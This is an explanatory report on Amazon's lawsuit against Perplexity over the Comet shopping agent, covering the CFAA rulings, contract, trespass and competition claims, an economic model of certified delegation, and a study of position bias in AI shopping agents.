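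On 19 August 2025, Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts. Perplexity got around it within 24 hours by releasing an update, according to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October. In the letter, Amazon (2025) also objected to the quality of Comet's shopping, arguing that it had designed its store around reviews, delivery speed, return rates and each customer's history, and that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method.

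Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when its Comet browser was shopping for someone (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). In the complaint, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon claimed a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers".

Perplexity replied that Comet should have the same permissions as the users it acts for. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, it also called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet out because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon.

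### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information that way and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

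On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet*, the court treated these as two separate requirements, so a shopper could let Comet use their password but couldn't give permission on Amazon's behalf.

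Amazon's terms supported this view. At the time, they limited agents to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet, however, had been working inside customers' accounts.

The order barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, and from creating or using accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. CyberScoop noted that the order covered giving other people the means to enter Amazon accounts, which is much of what a browser agent does for its users.

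Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to suspend it. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order for the length of the appeal, according to *US court overturns Amazon injunction against Perplexity AI* (Vimal, 2026). The order may therefore have had little effect on Comet's users.

### The appeal

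According to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle rivals in AI, and Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law. Several outside groups filed briefs asking the court to reverse the injunction, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute asked for the same result in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

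News publishers backed Amazon. Their trade group, Digital Content Next, argued that advertisers pay for people to see their ads, and that publishers can't measure their audience if agents look like human subscribers. It cited the online magazine Salon, which lost an advertiser worried about visits from software. A ruling that let any agent into a customer's shopping account would presumably let agents behind newspapers' paywalls too.

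At the hearing in June, one of the three judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old computer fraud law to AI (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

### Why the court treated the shopper as the visitor

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. Chesney had asked whose permission Comet needed, but the appeals court began with who was entering Amazon's computers and concluded that it was the shopper.

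The judges reached that answer by following the messages between the computers. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, sets out their account of how Comet's assistant works. In the case of the running shoes, it would go like this:

1. The shopper asks the assistant to find a pair of road-running shoes on Amazon.
2. The browser on the shopper's computer requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it there.
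3. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send an instruction back, such as to click on size 9.
5. The browser clicks, which sends another request from the shopper's computer to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers still played an active part because they directed the assistant inside customers' accounts. The court accepted that the servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but held that this didn't amount to entering Amazon's computers.

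The court also ruled out the assistant as the one accessing the computer, which left only the shopper. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

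The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits. The judges feared that under Amazon's reading, customers could face criminal liability for helping Perplexity enter Amazon's servers. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on who accesses a computer or causes the access.

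The judges gave more weight to which computer connects to Amazon than to who decides what it does there. The shopper chooses the goal, but Perplexity's servers choose most of the clicks, so a court that gave more weight to control could have concluded that Perplexity and the shopper were both visiting Amazon. An advantage of the judges' approach is that shoppers and developers can check which computer contacts the shop more easily than they can establish who was in charge.

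Amazon also failed to show that it needed urgent protection. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, including the risk that Comet would pick a worse price. It was also unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

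The ruling removed an order against Perplexity, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon can still try to detect Comet and block it.

### When users' consent was not enough

Ten years earlier, the Ninth Circuit had ruled against Power Ventures, a company in a position much like Perplexity's. Its website let people manage several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave Power Ventures access to their accounts, which it used to send messages promoting its service. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the company's network address, so Power Ventures switched to other addresses.

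In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that users' permission was no longer enough for Power Ventures to access Facebook once Facebook had told it to stop. The court gave the example of someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw that person out even though the friend gave permission.

Amazon's account of Comet has the same elements: willing users, a clear warning, a technical block and a way around it. The panel nevertheless distinguished the two cases because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, while Comet's requests came from each shopper's computer. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that the 2016 decision focused on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers.

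The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to a user's computer. A court had declined to treat that as access by the extension's maker. Unlike the extension, Comet also clicks and buys, but the panel treated it as decisive that in both cases the software maker's servers did not contact the site.

*Power Ventures* is still good law, so a platform can use it against a company that enters users' accounts from its own servers after being warned.

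### Agents that run on the provider's servers

Comet runs on the shopper's computer, but some agents, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser, send their requests from a remote computer. Cooley and Ropes & Gray warn that the result could be different if a provider's servers contact a shop directly. The court also left open whether a visit by a more autonomous agent would count as the provider's own.

Four cases give a rough guide to how the CFAA might apply.

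| Where the requests come from | What the agent does | Closest case | Likely position of the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper's computer | Collects data the site has already sent | *BrandTotal* | Not accessing the site |
| The shopper's computer | Logs in and buys | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Not accessing the site, because the shopper is |
| The provider's servers | Reads public product pages | *hiQ v. LinkedIn* | Accessing the site, but probably not "without authorization" |
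| The provider's servers | Logs in and buys after the site has told the provider to stop | *Power Ventures* | Possibly liable |

The third row is based on a 2022 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages was not access "without authorization". An agent that compares shoe prices without logging in therefore faces less legal risk than one that logs in to use a customer's saved card and address.

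The last row is the least certain. A provider could argue that the shopper is still the visitor and is only using a rented computer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling in McCarthy's article, points to a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that recorded programmes for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. But a Cablevision customer chose each programme, while a shopper who asks for "good running shoes" leaves many choices to the agent.

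Meta's agent, Muse, could raise this question next. According to Digital Trends, Meta says Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If Meta hosts that machine and it contacts shops directly, Amazon would have a stronger anti-hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

The ruling may also make it harder for shops to tell which visitors are agents. Providers now take less legal risk if they run agents on shoppers' computers instead of on their own servers. Shops have more trouble recognising these agents than traffic from a provider's servers, and browser fingerprints are less useful for spotting them.

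### The case after August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place.

On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court by telling the judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Constantin described both the complaint and the block as relying more on contract law than on hacking law.

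Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The appeals court's distinction between tools and people may not help Perplexity with that claim, because an employee who enters Amazon's site for work is a person and reaches the site directly, not through a customer.

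The judge has since removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). This means only that Amazon may try to prove those claims. They would be much stronger if Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers contact it directly when the assistant runs on those devices. The August ruling assumed that the servers didn't.

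So the same product could be lawful on a laptop and unlawful on a phone. Few shoppers would know which of their devices was sending the requests.

### Contract claims

In a footnote to the August ruling, the Ninth Circuit said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Breaking those terms can lead to a claim for breach of contract even when it isn't hacking.

Amazon's agreement is mainly with its customers, and suing them for using a shopping agent would be expensive and unpopular. Goldman notes that if the customer is the one accessing Amazon, the customer may be liable, possibly under the anti-hacking laws as well as for breach of contract. A criminal case against an ordinary shopper seems unlikely after the judges warned about that result. The Supreme Court also narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone who is allowed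 to use part of a computer system doesn't violate the law by using it for an improper purpose.

To hold Perplexity liable for breach of contract, Amazon could try to show that Perplexity itself accepted the terms, for instance when its staff opened accounts to test Comet. Amazon could also claim interference with contract, which means knowingly causing someone else to break an agreement. Its repeated warnings would help prove that Perplexity knew about the terms. Amazon would still have to prove that the breaches caused it loss, and its evidence of harm didn't impress the appeals court.

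The *hiQ* case should worry Perplexity. HiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won on the anti-hacking question in the Ninth Circuit, but the district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and Wilson Sonsini lists it among the claims the ruling left open. Amazon might invoke it over the update that evaded its August 2025 barrier. It would have to show that the barrier controlled access to copyrighted material, such as photographs and descriptions, and didn't just keep agents away from the checkout. A trademark claim would usually depend on whether shoppers wrongly thought that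 Amazon supplied or endorsed the agent. Stating that an app can shop at Amazon doesn't necessarily give that impression.

### The older claim of trespass

Before websites relied on the CFAA, eBay stopped unwanted visits from Bidder's Edge with a much older legal claim, trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable property. Bidder's Edge ran a site that let people compare auctions from many marketplaces. Its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day and at times accounted for about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. When eBay blocked its network addresses, Bidder's Edge used others.

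In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's auction listings without permission. The programs hadn't crashed eBay's site or slowed it noticeably, but the judge reasoned that other companies would do the same if the court allowed it, and that together they could overload eBay's servers.

California's Supreme Court made such trespass claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent thousands of critical emails to the company's staff. The court held that this wasn't trespass because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked, and Intel's objection to their content wasn't enough.

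A shopping agent looks more like those emails than like Bidder's Edge. An agent that opens 15 pages to buy one pair of shoes uses about as much server capacity as the shopper would. Amazon could argue that millions of agents comparing thousands of products would be a real burden, as the judge in the eBay case feared. It would need evidence of that burden, and lost advertising wouldn't count as damage to its computers.

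Goldman sees a difficult choice in cases like these, because server owners need legal support against hostile attacks but tend to claim more control than they need. If every website could make ordinary visits unlawful just by objecting, people would have to check whether they had permission before using each one.

### When a refusal might break the law

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (June 2026) argues that blocking agents can be exclusionary or misleading. A block is exclusionary if a powerful company uses it to keep rivals from competing, and misleading if it gives shoppers a false idea of what is happening.

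Perplexity has accused Amazon of stifling rivals. The usual reply is that a business may choose whom it deals with. The US Supreme Court recognised that freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) and reaffirmed it in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), but left room for exceptions when a monopolist is involved.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because the company had given up profitable business without a convincing reason.

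Amazon's position is easier to defend, because it never had a comparable arrangement with Comet or Muse to end. A provider would also have to show that Amazon had monopoly power and that the block harmed competition. Walmart's willingness to admit Muse helps Amazon, since a shopper whose agent can't use one large store can send it to another. Meta or Perplexity could reply that the block harms competition between shopping agents, because an agent that can't use the largest American online store is a worse product no matter how many other stores admit it.

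The *Aspen* reasoning could discourage Amazon from admitting Muse on a trial basis. If Amazon admitted Muse and later excluded it, Meta would have a stronger case than it has now. Amazon could reduce that risk by agreeing with Meta in advance on a fixed trial period.

Courts have occasionally ordered platforms to stop blocking a visitor. Early in the *hiQ* case, a judge ordered LinkedIn to remove the technical barriers that kept hiQ from collecting public profiles, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order. HiQ's business depended on the data, and it accused LinkedIn of interfering with its customer contracts. But the profiles were public, so the order gives little help to an agent trying to use a password-protected account.

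Misleading blocks may violate the federal ban on business practices likely to deceive reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The message Amazon showed to Muse users accurately stated the company's rules. A shop would take a greater risk if it told customers, without evidence, that an agent had stolen their data. Showing agents a false price or "sold out" notice to make them leave would also be risky, because the agent would pass the false information on to the shopper.

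### Competition and consumer regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. The case is about how Amazon treats sellers, including claims that it punishes them for offering lower prices elsewhere. It doesn't involve AI agents, but a finding that Amazon has monopoly power would establish one of the things an excluded agent provider has to prove in its own monopoly suit.

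European law is somewhat more open to claims for access. Under the traditional test, from the 1998 *Bronner* case, a dominant company must share its facilities only if rivals can't do without them, a refusal would eliminate competition, and there is no objective reason for it. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed that test for some digital platforms. Google had refused to let an app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that when a dominant company has designed a platform for other companies to use, refusing an app access can be abusive even if the app could survive without it.

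Amazon could reply that it opened its marketplace to sellers, not to other companies' shopping agents. That defence would be weaker if Amazon built a channel for some outside agents and kept others out. The court also accepted that a platform may refuse access that would endanger its security or is technically impossible, so a real problem with stored passwords could still justify a refusal.

The European Commission has already treated the exclusion of AI assistants as a possible abuse. In December 2025, it opened an investigation into a Meta policy that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and in February 2026 it announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken EU competition rules. The case is about chatbots that talk to people through a messaging service, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may buy from a shop. But an agent provider could use much of the same reasoning against a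 dominant marketplace.

Amazon's marketplace also falls under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms. Under Article 6(9), Amazon must give its users, and companies they authorise, continuous access to the data those users provide or generate there. A shopper could use this to let an agent see their past orders and learn their size. The article does not require Amazon to let the agent place orders.

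In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for how a company deals with other businesses, but only after it finds that the company has "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The CMA would have to designate Amazon's store separately before it could use these powers to require Amazon to admit agents on fair terms. It can act against misleading claims more quickly, because British consumer law applies to businesses of any size and the CMA can now fine offenders without going to court.

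## Whose interests access rules serve

The law leaves a platform largely free to refuse shopping agents, so its reasons matter a great deal. It may want to protect customers and its own systems from fraud, account theft, heavy traffic and bad purchases. It may also want to protect its advertising, its customer data and its own shopping agent. A platform may block an agent for both kinds of reasons at once.

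### Protecting shoppers and systems

According to Digital Trends, Amazon says Muse can open account pages and order histories when a shopper tells it to. Past orders can reveal an illness or a pregnancy, and a shopper who asks for running shoes may not realise how much else the agent can read.

Agents can also cost advertisers money. In its case against Perplexity, Amazon argued that it has to filter out AI traffic before charging for advertisements, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* (2026). If an agent loads a page with a shoe advertisement, no person has seen the advertisement, and the seller who placed it shouldn't have to pay.

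Amazon also complains about the quality of shopping through agents. In its *Statement about Perplexity*, Amazon called the experience of using Comet "significantly degraded". EMARKETER reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that outside agents often showed wrong prices and delivery estimates and lacked customers' shopping histories. Amazon could correct some of these faults by giving agents accurate data. It was exploring ways to do so in 2025, according to a report relayed in Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025).

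In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) explained why the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security evidence weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity also argued that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Smith accepted that the evidence gave Amazon some support. The ruling was about Comet, so it doesn't settle how safely Muse handles passwords.

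### Protecting revenue

Advertising brings in nearly a tenth of Amazon's revenue, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. EMARKETER expects Amazon's advertising revenue to reach $83.34 billion in 2026.

Jassy has said that outside agents aren't significantly affecting Amazon's advertising revenue, according to Sostav's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов* (2026). If so, Amazon didn't block Muse to stop existing losses. But Amazon was already keeping many agents out, which would have limited any losses, and the threat may grow. Sostav also cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents could make 10% to 20% of American online purchases by 2030.

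Amazon also has its own agent to promote. Jassy said more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Meta negocian levantar el bloqueo a Muse* (2026). In November 2026, while Muse was still blocked, Amazon began letting a small group of customers buy through Alexa by text message, according to CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*.

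Customer data can serve both the shopper and the retailer. Amazon now sells its shopping assistant's technology to other retailers, and David Dorf, who heads retail products at its cloud business, argued for the product in Modern Retail's *Why Amazon is selling its AI-powered shopping tools to other retailers* (2026). He said retailers know which items customers often return and which don't fit true to size. That knowledge would help someone buying shoes, but a retailer that shared it with outside agents would give up an advantage over them.

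### Evidence that would separate the two

One test of a platform's motive is whether it still refuses an agent that meets its stated safety conditions. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's robots.txt file tells 99 named agents to stay off the whole site, including GoogleAgent-Shopping, which identifies itself by a published name. So an agent that identifies itself can still be refused. That doesn't prove a commercial motive, because such an agent could still be careless with passwords. The test would be much clearer if Amazon published security conditions that guaranteed entry.

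Another test is whether the platform admits the agent once its provider pays. Amazon's talks with Meta about search results and advertising may provide an example. If Amazon lets Muse back in after Meta agrees to show advertisements but changes nothing about how it stores passwords, security would look like a secondary concern. If Amazon lets Muse back in after Meta changes its password storage but pays nothing, the security explanation would look much more plausible. Outsiders would learn very little from a deal that included both payment and new password storage.

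Amazon says that apps like Muse should wait for a business to opt in, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). But Amazon's own Buy for Me listed brands without asking and left them to opt out.

AI Central's *The Alexa Exception* reported that Walmart's Agent Gateway admits approved agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse without showing them payment information. Walmart's returns policy covers their purchases even when the agent didn't do what the shopper intended. Walmart faces many of the same thieves and technical attacks as Amazon, so its decision suggests that a large retailer can manage the risks without banning outside agents. But Walmart chooses the agents and makes them use its own channel, which is close to what Amazon says it wants.

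Amazon's objections to Muse's methods are reasonable, particularly to visits in which Muse doesn't identify itself. But commercial interests better explain why Amazon also turns away agents that do identify themselves, and why advertising is central to the talks.

### Bargaining over access

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) built an economic model of who should control an agent's access to a customer's account. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do what the account holder may do by hand. The account holder can withdraw this permission at any time. The agent acts in the account holder's name, can't do more than the account allows, and gets no general right to copy data or demand a special interface.

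The model has three parties: the user, the agent provider and the platform. It runs in four steps:

1. A rule settles who decides whether the agent may use the account.
2. Each party invests. The user sets up preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the site, and the platform builds logins and fraud prevention.
3. The parties bargain over the value they can create together.
4. The agent does its work, and each party receives its share.

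The investments come before the bargaining, so once Meta has paid to make Muse work well on Amazon, Amazon can threaten to block Muse unless Meta gives up more of the proceeds. Economists call this hold-up, and a provider that expects it will invest less.

Zhang and Xu divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing what a group produces. Each party's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

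In an invented example, the user, the platform and the agent together create 100 units of value. The user and the platform can create 40 without the agent, because people can shop for themselves. The user and the agent can create 60 without the platform's cooperation, or nothing if the platform has a veto. Every other combination creates nothing.

| Order of joining | User, agent, platform (with veto) | User, agent, platform (no veto) |
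|---|---|---|
| User, agent, platform | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 60, 40 |
| User, platform, agent | 0, 60, 40 | 0, 60, 40 |
| Agent, user, platform | 0, 0, 100 | 60, 0, 40 |
| Agent, platform, user | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Platform, user, agent | 40, 60, 0 | 40, 60, 0 |
| Platform, agent, user | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| **Average** | **40, 20, 40** | **50, 30, 20** |

The veto raises the platform's share from 20 to 40. If shopping agents didn't exist, the platform would also get 20, because it would split 40 equally with the user. So in this example, the platform gains from agents only if it has a veto.

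That gives the platform a reason to want a veto even over a perfectly safe agent, but also a reason not to block the agent forever, because that would leave the platform with 20. Amazon blocked Muse and then negotiated, which is consistent with this, but a platform with a real security concern might do the same.

### How a veto discourages investment

Now suppose the agent provider can improve its agent, for example by making it better at checking shoe sizes. The improvement adds 1 to the value of every productive combination that includes the agent. The provider's share is

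(2*V* + *v*<sub>UA</sub> + *v*<sub>AP</sub> − 2*v*<sub>UP</sub>) ÷ 6,

where *V* is the value all three create, and the other terms are the values that the user and agent, the agent and platform, and the user and platform create in pairs.

If the platform has a veto, the improvement raises only *V*, so the provider gains 2/6, or 1/3. Without a veto, it also raises *v*<sub>UA</sub>, and the provider gains 3/6, or 1/2. If the improvement costs 0.40, the provider will make it only when the platform has no veto, even though the improvement is worth 1 to the three parties together.

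In this model, losing the veto doesn't weaken the platform's incentive to improve its site. An improvement that adds 1 to each productive combination that includes the platform earns it 1/2 with or without the veto. But losing the veto halves the platform's total share, which could discourage a company from building a marketplace. Zhang and Xu start with a platform that already exists, so their model doesn't include that risk.

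Removing the veto also leaves a safety problem. An agent may leak data or overload a site, and the agent's provider doesn't bear all of the harm. In the model, a provider that prevents one unit of harm gains only a third of a unit, with or without a veto, so it will tend to spend too little on safety.

### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, under which a platform couldn't refuse an agent merely for being automated if it met a verifiable standard, but could keep out agents that failed. The standard would cover the user's authorisation, records of what the agent did, limits on how many requests it sends, the data it collects and the provider's response to security failures.

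In the invented example, certification raises the provider's share from 20 to 30, so the provider would seek it if meeting the standard cost less than 10. The platform would lose 20, so it would have a reason to oppose the scheme or to press for a standard that few agents could meet.

The paper's simulations compare certification with full control by the platform and full control by the user. "Welfare" is the value created minus investment costs and expected harm.

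| Who controls access | Provider's investment | Welfare | Shortfall from the best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| The user | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

In the simulation, removing the veto alone makes little difference. Most of the improvement comes from a standard that makes the provider invest nearly twice as much. Expected harm is 0.15 ÷ (1 + 2*i*), where *i* is the provider's investment. The best standard caps expected harm at 0.0305, which requires *i* to be about 1.96. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the provider might not choose to invest that much, so the scheme could need subsidies or other incentives.

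### How much the simulations show

Zhang and Xu chose their numbers to illustrate their argument and didn't measure them in any real market. Some of the numbers also don't fit the paper's equations. The investments listed for certified delegation should produce output of about 13.1, but the paper reports 11.52. Recalculating welfare from the listed investments gives about 8.6 under platform control, 8.8 under user control and 9.6 under certification. The ranking is the same as in the paper, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

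The listed settings also include no cost for writing the standard or auditing agents. On the recalculated figures, certification beats user control by about 0.8. If running the scheme cost more than that, user control would be better.

The larger problem is that the results depend on how dangerous agents are, which Amazon and Perplexity dispute. In a version of the model meant to resemble online shopping, extra investment produced a gain of $3.73 billion a year, and lower risk produced $0.05 billion. These amounts follow from the model's settings and aren't estimates for Amazon. The gain from lower risk was small largely because the settings made the risk small to begin with.

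In another simulation, with a higher risk and only 15% of the provider's investment going to security, platform control beat user control in 46% of the combinations tested. Zhang and Xu also tried 14 variations of the main model. Providers invested less under platform control in all 14, and certification gave the best result in 13. The model therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a veto discourages investment than to any particular safety standard.

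### Who could write and audit the standard

Zhang and Xu consider three possible certifiers. A platform knows its own systems best, but Amazon, for example, would be judging rivals to its own assistant. A government agency would have no shopping agent to promote, but might update the rules too slowly. Independent auditors under public oversight would partly avoid both problems, and Zhang and Xu find this option more attractive when the platform competes with the agents it would judge.

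Companies already write technical standards together. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Stripe and Salesforce joined the technical council for the Universal Commerce Protocol in April 2026, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy*. Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair were already members. These companies have the expertise to write a safety standard, but each also has an interest in who gets access, so shoppers and small agent providers would need their own representatives.

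A standard written by these companies would also probably leave the veto in place. The Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and the software company Sierra published in October 2026, lets a shopper connect an agent to a business, but the business decides what the agent may reach, according to AI Central. Certified delegation would take part of that decision away from the business. It would probably require a law, because a platform that profits from its veto is unlikely to agree voluntarily.

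If agent providers pay the auditors, the auditors may be lenient to keep their business. A fixed fee would matter little to Meta but could keep a small developer out of the market. Charging both platforms and agent providers in proportion to their sales would spread the cost more fairly, though shoppers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

Zhang and Xu's scheme lets platforms receive payment for access, which could cover their costs and make them more willing to take part. But a platform that can't refuse a certified agent could still shut it out by charging high fees, such as $50 for every pair of shoes. The scheme would need a limit on fees or an outside body to review them.

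### How a refused agent would appeal

A provider might appeal an auditor's refusal to certify its agent, or a platform's refusal to admit an agent that is already certified. Audits will sometimes reject safe agents and approve unsafe ones, so Zhang and Xu want providers to be able to appeal and reapply. They also want platforms to log their reasons for a refusal and to lift emergency suspensions after a limited time.

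Suppose a shoe shop suspends a certified agent for sending too many requests. An appeal could work like this:

1. The shop sends the provider its reason and the records of the requests.
2. The provider fixes the fault or disputes the records.
3. The auditor tests the agent again.
4. If the agent passes and the shop still refuses it, an outside body decides.

The outside body would have to act quickly, because a shopper whose agent can't buy shoes today will buy them another way, and a provider that wins its dispute after six months may have lost most of its customers. One remedy would be to readmit the agent for low-risk tasks, such as comparing products, while the dispute over payments continues. Zhang and Xu already want separate permissions for comparing and paying.

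They would also make each party responsible for the failures it can best prevent. The provider would be responsible for an agent that exceeds its permissions, the platform for an arbitrary refusal, and the auditor for a grossly negligent review. This protects platforms more than an order to admit every agent would, and protects providers more than Amazon's current terms do.

### The kind of AI a platform prefers

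A platform may also welcome AI that chooses products for shoppers if this raises the platform's income. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that earns a commission on sales. The model has three products, of high, middle and low quality. The platform hosts two of them, and another shop sells the remaining one.

Without AI, shoppers compare the two hosted products and give too much weight to whichever stands out more, price or quality. Guo and colleagues compare two ways for AI to help. With assistance, the AI shows the shopper the best two of all three products and lets the shopper choose. With delegation, it picks the best one and the shopper approves the purchase. In both cases, the AI ranks the products strictly by what the shopper values.

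Assistance can still leave some shoppers worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper used to compare a premium pair of shoes at $120 with a basic pair and bought the premium one. With AI available, the premium price falls to $110, and the assistant shows that pair beside a middling one at $82. The $28 difference now stands out, so the shopper buys the middling pair. The shopper spends $38 less than before but gets shoes worth $40 less to them. An agent that made the choice itself would have picked the premium pair at $110.

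The platform earns at least as much from delegation as from any other AI design in the model, and it earns the most by hosting the high-quality and middle-quality products. One reason is that an agent gives full weight to quality, so sellers of better products can sometimes charge more, which raises the platform's commission.

But the platform's best design with AI can earn it less than its best design without AI, partly because AI sends some buyers to a shop outside the platform. A platform could therefore prefer delegation to assistance but prefer having neither. Shoppers as a group may gain or lose from AI.

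The model helps explain why a platform would build its own agent. It is less useful for explaining why Amazon blocked Muse, because the platform in the model earns no advertising revenue and chooses the AI itself. That platform can also design the AI and its product range together, which Amazon can't do with Meta's agent.

### Steering agents after letting them in

A platform that admits an outside agent still decides which products the agent sees first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects what agents buy. They built a mock shop called ACES that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight types of product, they created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and varying their prices, ratings and review counts. They also randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

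All three main models in the study favoured the top row. Other things being equal, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as the same product directly below. The figure was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two.

Telling a model to ignore position did not significantly change its position bias. The bias also remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a ranked list of product data. An approved channel that keeps an agent away from a page's advertisements may therefore still influence the agent's choice through the order of the results.

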